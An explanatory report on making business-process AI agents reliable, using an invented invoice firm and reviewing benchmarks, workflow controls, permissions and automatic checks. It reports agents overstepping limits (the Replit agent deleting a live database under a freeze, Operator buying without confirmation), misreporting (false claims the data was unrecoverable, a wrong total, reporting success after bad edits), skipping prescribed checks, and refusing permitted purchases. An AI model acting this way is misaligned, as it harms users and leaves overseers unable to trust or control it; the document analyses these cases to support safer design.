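SOP-Bench grades agents on their final answers, so an agent can pass without following the procedure. Schabert and Peters reran the identity-check procedure with four open-weight models and checked which tools each agent called. Between 31 and 49 per cent of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the prescribed verification tools.

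An auditor cannot recheck 10,000 invoices a month, so she takes a sample and tests whether the firm's controls, such as comparing each invoice with its purchase order, operated. Suppose the agent pays one of the box supplier's invoices without requesting the purchase order. The amount happens to be right and the ledger looks normal, but the payment is not evidence that the control works, because without the comparison a forged invoice would have been paid in the same way.

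Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, measured such shortcuts in an experimental multi-agent payment system. They ran 18 models on 1,000 requests, five times each, and compared the sequence of handovers between agents with the prescribed one. A correct payment has ten handovers, including a return to an earlier agent so that the user can confirm. When the user wrote something direct, such as "Process my payment", some models skipped the confirmation and made only eight handovers. All eight belonged to the prescribed route, so precision was 8/8 and recall 8/10. Such a run scores 88.9 per cent, the harmonic mean of the two.

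Ten of the 18 models took this shortcut at least once, including GPT-4.1, which had perfect scores on the measures that ignore the order of steps. Huang and colleagues call the skipping systematic because every shortcut followed the same path, but most of the models rarely did it. GPT-4.1's average of 99.96 per cent on payments corresponds to four or five shortened runs out of 1,250. Even so, the researchers point out that PCI-DSS, the security standard for payment cards, requires auditable workflows, and a missing confirmation leaves a gap in the record.

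The problem looks far larger in regulated customer service. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, with a language model playing the customer. The agents reached the right outcome in 69 per cent of 840 runs, but they also met every process requirement in only 14 per cent. The researchers call a run with the right outcome but a faulty process a "false-pass".

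In one example, two agents file identical disputes over an unauthorised bank transaction, but one doesn't tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation or where to send it. US rules require that notice in this case. The omission matters even though the disputes are identical, because a customer who doesn't know about the requirement may not send the confirmation.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the grading. Huang and colleagues tracked handovers, whereas Yu and colleagues failed a run if it missed any item on a checklist, however minor. In 329 of the 466 false passes, only a language model acting as judge found a fault. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95 per cent of the judge's failing verdicts, which suggests that most of the faults were real under the benchmark's rules. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, so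 it may be less accurate on new ones. Failing the benchmark also does not mean that anyone broke the law.

### Rewriting the procedure for the agent

Schabert and Peters provide the best available estimate of how much vague wording lowers an agent's success rate. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 several versions of twelve SOP-Bench procedures. It got 61 per cent of tasks right with the original text. Adding a list of tools changed almost nothing, and early trials that only inserted words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" did no better. Success rose to 83 per cent when the rewritten text named the exact tool for each step, stated the thresholds and covered the edge cases.

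Some of this gain came from agents inferring answers from the clearer text without calling the tools. If only runs that used at least half of the expected tools are counted, the rise was from 61 to 78 per cent. The researchers had also corrected the procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks.

At the invented firm, "compare the invoice with the order" might be expanded to tell the agent to retrieve the order with a named tool, add up every charge that the order does not list, and include charges from earlier invoices for the same order. The agent would be allowed to accept transport charges of up to 100 euros in total, and would have to book pallet charges as deposits and escalate everything else. A clerk may find the longer text tedious, but it settles four of the doubts described above. It needs its own test, because even a rewording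 that keeps the meaning can change a model's output.

Agents may be able to write some procedures themselves. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao) reports that an agent that wrote its own executable procedures made the strongest and most consistent tool calls on the benchmark's supply-chain tasks. Such an agent might work out a sensible order of steps, but it could not discover a fact such as a pallet refund unless a document or record mentioned it.

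### Supplying what the company knows

Kirchdorfer and colleagues at SAP Signavio, a process-software company, propose an "organizational memory" shared by all of a company's agents. Software breaks policies and procedures into units that each contain one rule. Each unit records when the rule applies, what it requires, why it exists and which document it comes from. A program compares each new unit with the existing ones to find duplicates and conflicts, and an expert decides whether to accept the change. If the company lowers its limit for price differences from 250 to 100 euros, one edit updates the rule for every agent that uses it.

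A test of the idea used ten requests to a purchasing agent, each repeated four times, and nine invented documents containing 11 relevant rules. Without company documents, the agent acted in line with the rules in 30 per cent of runs. With ordinary retrieval of the five closest passages, it did so in 70 per cent of runs with GPT-4.1 and 80 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the memory, the figures rose to 88 and 95 per cent.

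Ten requests are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers also did not test the simplest alternative, giving the agent all nine documents, because they consider it unrealistic for a large company. It would be realistic for a small one, and the experiment does not show whether the memory would work better. In most of the remaining mistakes, the agent refused permitted purchases, which the researchers traced to a rule that the software had made too broad when extracting it. An expert who approves hundreds of such rules could easily miss an error like this.

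### Testing on past cases and keeping versions

Before the firm uses new instructions, it can run them on old invoices with the posting and payment tools switched off, and compare the proposed actions with what the clerks did. Suppose it takes 500 invoices from last spring and finds 40 differences (illustrative figures). Someone has to read all 40, because each could be the agent's mistake, a clerk's mistake or a rule that nobody wrote down. If 3 per cent of invoices carry a pallet charge, the sample should contain about 15 of them, and the test would reveal the deposits. The sample may contain no invoices in Swiss francs, so the firm should add rare kinds of invoice to it.

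The comparison should cover the steps as well as the results, or an agent that never opens the purchase order could pass. The firm should also set aside some invoices that it doesn't use to revise the instructions. If someone edits the instructions until all 500 invoices come out right, that result is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new invoices.

The log for each invoice should identify the version of the instructions, the tool descriptions, the retrieved passages and the model. If the firm discovers in September that the agent has been using the wrong limit since June, it can use the logs to list the affected invoices and recover the money. Each version also needs a start date and a rule for invoices that span a change, such as one that arrives in May and reaches the agent in June. A named owner should approve each change.

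### Gaps that staff had covered

Supporters of agents can reply that many of these faults predate the agent. The manual omitted the pallet refund for years, and the firm got its money back only because certain clerks knew about it. If they had left, the refunds might have stopped even without an agent. Two clerks may also have treated pallet charges differently for years without anyone noticing, whereas writing instructions for an agent forces the firm to decide how to treat them.

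Some evidence supports this reply. Wang and colleagues had to resolve contradictions in procedures that were in everyday use at Meituan, where staff had presumably worked around them. Schabert and Peters also found faults, such as wrong tool names and incorrect branches, in the procedures they rewrote for four domains, but the rewriting may have introduced some of these.

But people find a gap in the instructions only if they look for it. A clerk who is puzzled by a pallet charge may ask a colleague, and the question shows that a rule is missing. The agent may post the invoice without asking, and then make 300 wrong bookings a month that look normal. New gaps will also open as suppliers and prices change. If the firm has dismissed its experienced clerks by then, it has lost the people most likely to notice the gaps and know what the missing rules should be.

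## What limits the agent: fixed steps, permissions and automatic checks

The firm can write "never pay an invoice that has no purchase order" in the agent's standing instructions, and the model will probably comply nearly every time. The firm can also configure the payment program to reject any payment without a valid order number. This check still works when the model misses the instruction, because ordinary software applies it. The firm can use such software to fix the order of the steps, restrict what the agent's account can do, and test each result before the next program accepts it.

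### Who holds the order of steps

A workflow engine running the firm's six steps starts the posting step only after the comparison has returned a result. If the whole procedure is in the prompt instead, the agent can go straight from reading the invoice to paying it.

Schabert and Peters measured what happens when software, rather than the model, controls the order of steps. Some agents received the full text of the rewritten procedures at the start. Others received the same procedures one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the model reported a result in a fixed format. The experiment covered 15,475 runs on 13 SOP-Bench procedures, with four open-weight models.

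The table gives the results for 12 of the procedures. A run counts as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. A correct answer is "backed" if it comes from such a run. The changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Model | Followed procedure, full text | Followed procedure, step by step | Change in correct answers | Change in backed answers |
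|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% | 95% | +2.3* | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 | +0.4* |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 | −1.7* |

The share of runs in which the agent reached the correct answer without following the procedure fell from between 2.1 and 4.5 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. On the identity-check procedure, these shortcuts had made up as much as 49 per cent of a model's correct answers, and that share fell to at most 8 per cent. Part of this improvement follows directly from the design, since the agent has to report on each step before it receives the next.

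GLM 5's runs also became easier to predict. It called its tools in six different sequences when it had the full text of a dangerous-goods procedure, but always in the same sequence when it received one step at a time. The small model averaged 20 different sequences per procedure with the full text, and even more with single steps.

However, the three larger models gave fewer correct answers when they received the steps one at a time. Some of the lost answers were shortcuts, which would be no loss to an auditor. But on procedures with many branches, the models also lost backed answers because they could not look ahead. An invoice agent could have the same trouble if step 3 covers delivery charges and only step 4 explains that pallet charges are deposits. It would accept the 180 euros as freight before reading step 4. Averaged over the four models, the share of backed answers fell by 21.6 points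 on video classification and by 14 points on one of the referral-abuse procedures. The largest gain, 39.8 points, came on a procedure for detecting faked web traffic. Step-by-step delivery also cost between 2.1 and 2.9 times as much.

With step-by-step delivery, the stronger models follow the procedure better only on the loose measure. The share of runs that call every expected tool falls from 87 to 84 per cent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 per cent for Kimi K2.5. The server also moves to the next step when the model reports that it has finished the current one, so a false report would move it on too. A workflow engine for payments can be stricter by fetching the purchase order itself and refusing to start the posting step if there is none.

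### Designs in between

A firm can combine a set workflow with an agent that makes some of the decisions. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes CUGA FLO, an IBM system that leaves the order of steps to an existing workflow engine. (BPM stands for business process management.) The engine pauses at set points and calls an agent to carry out a task, choose a branch, or propose a change of route.

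Their example is a loan application. An agent first works out a credit score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold of 0.6. A model takes part only if the score is missing or the loan is above 50,000, and loans that large must meet a stricter threshold. Before approval, another agent checks the application against a written policy that bars applicant 4321 for regulatory reasons. That applicant's score of 0.82 is high enough, but the agent proposes jumping to the rejection step, and the engine carries out the jump.

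Before any such proposal reaches the engine, a program outside the model checks it against a list of permitted actions. In the loan process, the agent may continue, jump to another step or end the process, but it may not skip the next step or swap two steps. If the agent proposes a prohibited action, the program substitutes a default, such as continuing.

This list limits the agent whatever the model outputs, but it is coarse. It restricts types of action rather than destinations, so an agent that is permitted to jump can jump to any remaining step. In an invoice process, it could skip the comparison and jump to the payment. "Continue" would also be a bad default there, because if the agent proposed to stop a suspicious payment and the list did not permit stopping, the process would make the payment.

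Fournier and Limonad acknowledge that CUGA FLO cannot guarantee an agent will follow its written policy. Enforcing the bar on applicant 4321 therefore depends on a model reading a short text correctly, although one line of ordinary code could check the number with certainty. The paper gives two runs of the loan process as an illustration but no error rates.

*Agentic Business Process Management*, a research manifesto (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), calls the general idea "framed autonomy". An agent decides for itself within rules about what it must and must not do. One of the paper's examples is a university that rejects late assignments. The university could require the agent to look up the student, record the rejection and send an email, in that order. Or it could just prohibit the agent from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student, and let the agent choose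 the order of the steps.

For invoices, the frame might be the rule that no payment goes out before a successful comparison. The agent could then assign the ledger code before or after it finds the order, which makes no difference to the firm. But if the rule exists only in the prompt, nothing enforces it. Calvanese and colleagues also describe a purchasing process in which staff and agents can create and pay orders only through a central system. That system enforces its rules even if the agent disregards them. One such rule is four-eyes approval, which requires a second person to agree. The manifesto sets out a research programme and does not test any of these designs.

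*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work. In their system, SemTalk, the process model determines when an activity runs and the agent determines how to do it. Most of the researchers work for Semtation, the company behind SemTalk.

This simple division is probably enough for the invented firm, because its six steps rarely need rearranging and only the search for a missing order number requires much freedom.

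### What the agent's account can do

Even when an agent follows the steps in order, it can do damage within one of them, for example by paying the wrong supplier. What it can do depends on the credentials that the harness uses to run its tools. If they belong to a clerk, the agent can do everything the clerk can, and the accounting program records its postings under the clerk's name. If the agent has its own account, the firm can restrict that account, list everything posted from it, and lock it without locking out the clerk.

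The principle of least privilege is to give each account only the access that its job requires. For the firm's invoice agent, that might look like this (an illustrative set of permissions):

| Step | The account can | The account cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Open the invoice mailbox | Send email outside the firm |
| Find and compare the order | View purchase orders and delivery records | Change an order |
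| Assign a code and post | Add entries for new invoices | Alter or delete earlier entries |
| Schedule the payment | Request a payment to the bank account on file | Change bank details or add a supplier |

The accounting program has to enforce these restrictions, because leaving "change bank details" off the agent's list of tools does not remove its account's right to change them. If a programmer later adds a general tool that runs any database command, the agent can use it to change bank details.

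Spending limits have to cover totals as well as single payments. If the firm caps each payment at 5,000 euros, the box supplier's 4,180 euros passes, but so would 50 mistaken payments of that amount, which add up to 209,000 euros. A second cap of 10,000 euros per supplier per day would stop the third such payment to the same supplier in a day. Calvanese and colleagues suggest that a firm could translate an overall spending limit into limits for individual agents. The firm then has to check that these add up to no more than the overall limit, because three agents with a cap of 10,000 euros each can send the same supplier 30,000 euros a day. The caps will also hold up large invoices that are correct, and someone has to release those.

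Separation of duties means that no single person or account can complete a sensitive transaction alone. In accounts departments, the classic rule is that whoever changes a supplier's bank details cannot pay that supplier. Suppose somebody forges a letter from the box supplier announcing a new bank account. An agent with both rights could accept the letter, change the details and pay the forger in one run. If the duties are separate, the letter goes to a clerk, who can phone the supplier on a number she already has. The agent can pay only into an account she has confirmed. Splitting the duties between two agents would protect the firm less if both used the same model, since both might accept the same forgery.

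Incoming documents can also contain instructions written to make the agent act against the firm's interests. Careful standing instructions may reduce this risk, but the firm should not rely on them alone. Calvanese and colleagues point out that a manipulated agent can do less harm if it has access only to what its part of the process requires. The firm's agent could not change bank details, whatever an invoice contained, but it could still post a false invoice and pay it within its caps.

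### The Replit deletion and the Operator purchase

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a programming agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (SFist, 2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Neither the freeze nor the instruction removed the agent's ability to delete the data.

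Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never be possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its system for restoring earlier versions, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it keeps the agent from accessing live data during development, so nobody has to rely on the model to follow an instruction not to make changes.

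The agent's messages "admitting" that it had "panicked" received much press attention, but they are weak evidence of what caused the deletion because a model generates such text in reply to a question. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, and he then recovered the data himself.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and a programming session differs from an invoice process run on standing instructions. But an accounts department could easily make the same mistake, for example by testing a new agent with a login that also gives access to the live ledger.

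The Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes a second case, which is smaller and better documented. The columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, asked Operator, a browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was a tip and fees. Operator then reported a total of $19.68.

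OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation before any purchase and conceded that it had fallen short of its safeguards. At least some of those safeguards were in the model itself. OpenAI writes in *Introducing Operator* that it trained the agent to hand over to the user for logins and payment details. Fowler had already logged in to the grocery services so that Operator could compare prices, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. If he had removed the cards first, Operator could still have looked for eggs but could not have charged them to him.

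AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI's later agent mode in ChatGPT asks for permission before making a purchase, and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Such training may well make unwanted payments rarer, but a spending cap at the bank would still limit the loss from any that occur.

### What automatic checks catch

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still enter a wrong figure in a field it is allowed to edit. The firm can test each result automatically before it reaches the ledger. The simplest test is format validation, in which a program checks that every required field is present and holds the right kind of value. For example, a purchasing system may accept only NB, UB and FO as codes for order types, but a model can easily supply a plausible but invalid value such as "NORMAL".

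In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, Khan and Farea (2026) tested how much it helps to give an agent the valid options in advance. When the agent received lists of valid codes, it stopped inventing codes but still used invalid field names in 46 per cent of the runs that wrote data. When it received a full description of the fields, codes and links between records, only 3 of 101 runs included an invalid call. The services it called were simulated, and they rejected missing fields and invalid codes so that the agent could try again. In a separate test with 81 multi-step requests, the agent completed only 38.7 per cent of the tasks, so a description of the valid fields is far from enough to get the work done.

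Duplicate detection compares each invoice's supplier, number and amount with those of earlier invoices. It catches the box supplier's invoice when it arrives by email and again by post. It can miss a second copy if the model misreads the invoice number, or if the supplier reissues the bill under a new number.

Matching compares the invoice with a record that existed before it arrived, usually the purchase order and sometimes also a delivery record. The matching program should fetch the order itself, because if the agent supplies both the invoice total and the order total, a single misreading can make the two agree.

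The next table shows how the three checks apply to possible errors with the box supplier under the firm's original rule, which allows up to 200 euros in delivery charges on top of the 4,000-euro order.

| Error | Format validation | Duplicate detection | Match with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns the total as "about 4,180" | Caught | Not reached | Not reached |
| The supplier sends the same invoice twice | Passes | Caught | Caught if the order already shows as billed |
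| The model reads 4,180 euros as 4,810 | Passes | Passes | Caught, 810 euros above the order |
| The model reads a delivery charge of 18 euros as 180 | Passes | Passes | Passes, within the 200 euros allowed |
| The supplier bills for all the boxes but delivers half | Passes | Passes | Passes unless the firm also checks deliveries |

The misread delivery charge costs the firm 162 euros, and none of the three checks can catch it. They confirm only that 180 is a number, that the invoice is new and that the amount is within the limit. Only the invoice shows that the charge was 18 euros. A program could also check that the items add up to the printed total of 4,018 euros, which would catch this error if the model read the total correctly. If the model also misread the total as 4,180, the figures would add up and the payment would go out.

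Fowler's column includes a real error of this sort. He asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for 13 dollars a month. The provider's page offered a plan for 13 dollars less than the 68 he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. Format validation would have accepted 13 dollars because it is a valid price. Fowler noticed the error only because the price seemed too low.

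Tightening a check gives people more cases to review. If the firm lowered its allowance for delivery charges to zero, the match would catch the 18 euros misread as 180. But it would also stop every invoice with a genuine delivery charge, and a clerk would have to look at each one.

### How often builders add such limits

The largest count of these limits comes from n8n, the platform on which Ye and colleagues had tried ProAgent. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) covers 6,003 public n8n workflows that include a language model, excluding duplicates and trivial examples. Each workflow is a file that lists the steps, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers analysed these files without running them. The model's most common main task was generating text (31 per cent of workflows), followed by extracting information (18 per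 cent).

Only 1,829 of the workflows, about 30 per cent, had any of the platform's error handling. The researchers worked backwards from each error-handling setting and counted it as connected to a language model's output if they reached a model before any other tool or error handler. They found such settings in 684 workflows, or 11 per cent of the total.

Even these settings offer little protection against a wrong amount. Most of them control whether a workflow continues after an error, repeats a failed step, or passes on output when a step has produced none. Steps that deliberately stop the workflow with an error made up only about 2 per cent. If a model returns 180 instead of 18, the step has not technically failed, so a retry setting would not repeat it.

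Tang and colleagues also traced the connections forward from each model, for up to six steps, to check whether its output could reach an outside action such as sending a message or calling another service.

| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
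| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Path could not be resolved | 372 | 6.20% |

Each workflow has one label, even if it contains several paths. The label is "a person" if at least one path includes an approval, and "workflow logic" if at least one path includes a condition or parser and none includes a person. Some workflows in these two groups may also contain a direct path, so the share with at least one direct path is probably higher than 26.52 per cent. But the researchers looked for explicit signs of approval, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and may have missed approvals that builders labelled differently. They checked 200 workflows by hand and found that their program had traced the paths correctly.

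Not every step in the "workflow logic" group does much to limit the agent, either. The group includes a condition that holds back payments above 5,000 euros, but also a parser that only turns the model's answer into labelled fields.

These figures describe public templates, many of which are tutorials and demonstrations. They are good evidence that the examples people copy rarely include an approval. We can infer little from them about what companies run, because companies usually keep their production workflows private and may add their own checks when they start from a template. The files show how people designed the workflows, but not how often a model's output was wrong or whether a check caught it.

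One of the templates processes invoices. A user uploads an invoice to the chat service Slack, and a program turns the image or document into plain text. A Claude model extracts the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code cleans up the model's answer, puts the numbers into a standard form and looks for duplicates. It compares what is left with earlier records in a database, and this comparison determines the next step. In unclear cases the workflow sends a message to Slack, where a person can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it.

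This design is careful by the standards of the collection, since the model never updates the database itself. But as Tang and colleagues point out, the checks test for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous results, and none fully compares the extracted amounts with the original invoice. The model does not receive the original either, so if the first program drops a decimal point, the model may copy the wrong amount from the faulty text.

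The extracted fields also affect which invoices go to a person. A misread amount that looks consistent can pass every check and never appear in the Slack queue. Tang and colleagues suggest having a person or a second model check the content. The invented firm can catch many of these errors more easily by comparing each invoice with its purchase order, which recorded what the firm expected to pay before the invoice arrived.

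## Getting the same job right every time

An agent that handles 97 per cent of invoices correctly may look dependable to a clerk who watches it process a dozen, but at the invented firm it gets 300 wrong every month. How hard these errors are to deal with depends on whether they share a cause.

If the 300 errors are scattered across all suppliers, a clerk who checks 200 invoices at random finds about six. She can correct those, but she can't tell from them where to look for the other 294. If all 300 are instead on invoices from one large supplier, which prints the total before tax in bold, and the agent keeps reading this figure as the amount due, the clerk again finds about six errors, but all on that supplier's invoices. She can then correct the rest of that supplier's invoices and handle new ones herself until somebody changes the instructions.

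Concentrated errors can still do more damage, because the firm underpays one supplier 300 times and may lose that supplier. They are also harder to catch by running every invoice twice before posting. If errors occur at random, the two runs disagree on about 580 invoices, which a clerk can check, and both are wrong on only about nine. With the misread tax, both runs produce the same wrong total on all 300 invoices, so comparing them doesn't reveal the errors.

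### Measuring repeated success

The usual measure in programming is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but an invoice agent usually gets only one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks.

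To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times. The estimate for that task is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from those n, in which every run succeeded. With k = 3 and four successes in five runs, there are 10 possible groups and 4 contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.4.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, defines a second measure, outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time, because outcomes vary most at that rate, and 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The overall score is the mean over all tasks.

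The next table compares two imaginary agents with the same average.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | almost 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Many of the invoices the firm receives differ only in date and amount, so pass^8 is a rough guide to the chance that the agent will handle eight of them in a row correctly.

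An agent that fails on the same kinds of invoice every time is easier to manage than one that has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice. If the consistent agent fails on invoices in foreign currencies, for example, the firm can give those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. This only works if the firm can find a feature that the failures share and that someone can recognise in advance.

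Outcome consistency also has to be read alongside the average success rate, since an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1. Using only a few runs inflates the score. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of its true 0.64.

### Why two runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software normally chooses among the likely ones with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word, yet the results can still differ between runs. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this partly to rounding. Computers add long lists of rounded numbers in an order that can depend on how many other requests the server is processing, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. If two words are almost equally probable, that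 difference can change which one the software picks, and that affects all the later text.

Unclear tasks make this worse, as with the pallet charge. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists ambiguity in the task as a source of unreliability, alongside randomness during the run and variation in the agent's behaviour. In the same paper, an agent running GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of its computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent all ten times.

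### τ-bench and its grading errors

Yao and colleagues devised pass^k for a benchmark of 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's policy permits only one of these. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and its messages state the two sums the customer asked about. A program can check this without human judgment. However, an agent could also pass if it broke the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

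GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, had an average success rate of about 61 per cent on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of about 25 per cent. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. This places it between the two imaginary agents.

Automatic grading depends on a correct answer key. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous tasks, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser's team used only the other 26. Agents scored much higher on these, and their stated confidence matched their results better, since an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that is marked wrong every time still counts as consistent.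 Older scores on the full airline set are therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail. More recent versions of the benchmark include corrections, and *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation to Southeast Asian languages, builds on them.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics. The table shows what each dimension covers.

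| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it | Example from the invoice process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task | The same pallet charge counts as freight in one run and as a deposit in the next |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when conditions change | Injected faults, altered data formats and five rewordings of each task | The search for the order times out |
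| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence fits its results | The agent rates its own work from 0 to 100 after each task | The agent reports 95 per cent confidence in a wrong ledger code |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violation is | GPT-4o reads the record of each run | The agent pays the wrong amount |

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that have short factual answers but require an agent to search the web, read files or run code.

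The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still have a high average.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. This may be because the airline agents choose from a small set of tools, whereas a web search can go wrong in many more ways. If so, an invoice agent with a few well-defined tools should resemble the airline agents more closely.

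Outcome consistency was low for all models, and improving a model can reduce it. If a model fails a task every time and its successor solves it half the time, accuracy rises but consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to reach a solution. The agents also tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This may not matter when an agent is answering a question, but it does if the agent sometimes requests a payment before comparing the invoice with the purchase order.

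Most models coped well with injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers started a fault on 20 per cent of calls. According to the pseudocode in their appendix, the program that injected the fault then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would therefore have reached the agent, which is roughly 2 per cent of all calls.

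Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each one in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several were markedly less accurate on GAIA. The firm's standing instructions stay the same from one invoice to the next, so the finding matters mainly for covering emails, which every supplier words differently, and for the firm's edits to the instructions.

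Recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than earlier ones, but they were not consistently better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. This matters when a firm uses confidence scores to choose which cases to review.

They also broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the researchers looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where the customer talked the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Severe violations were rare, but an accounts department has good reason to worry about wrong charges and refunds, because most of its work is handling amounts.

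The study covers only two benchmarks, with one kind of agent software for each. On a set of 26 tasks, each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points. The findings on violations depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the rewordings sometimes change the task. One printed example names Paris, although the original question left the agent to work out the city. Rabanser and colleagues note that they set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so agents with a higher setting may be less consistent than the results suggest.

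The overall score may also understate recent progress, because two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models and had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed, before release, the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion and the Operator purchase. That is plausible, but they did not test either product.

### Does a more capable model solve the problem?

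Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a separate concern from capability. They accept that a model that got every task right would also be perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant in practice because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

Their reply is less convincing for a firm whose job stays the same, because its invoices do not get harder when benchmarks do. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of success on every invoice would make about ten errors a month, with a pass^8 of 0.99 and an outcome consistency of nearly 1. The clerks could tolerate ten scattered errors, unless one of them involved a very large payment.

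Some evidence supports the objection. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on programming for business-management software. On its bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 11.9 points on pass^5. Opus 4.6 must have consistently solved some tasks that Opus 4.5 solved only occasionally.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on office work. The researchers, many of them at Microsoft, built 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A program then checked whether the agent had made all the required changes to the records and no others. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

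| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 runs | Average success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 resembles the steady agent much more than the other two. A firm could in principle give it the half of the tasks it always completes and keep the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89 per cent of tasks, but its results varied between success and failure on 78 per cent of all tasks. Its average is only 15 points below Claude Opus 5's, but it would be far harder to manage. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies also change from run to run.

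Most failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search that the agent did not recover from. In about 10 per cent of failures, averaged across the models, the agent made a change that left the records wrong, sometimes while reporting success. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 2 per cent of failures, or about 67 in every 10,000 runs. Silent errors may be more common than this, because agents also sometimes carried on after a tool error as if the action had worked.

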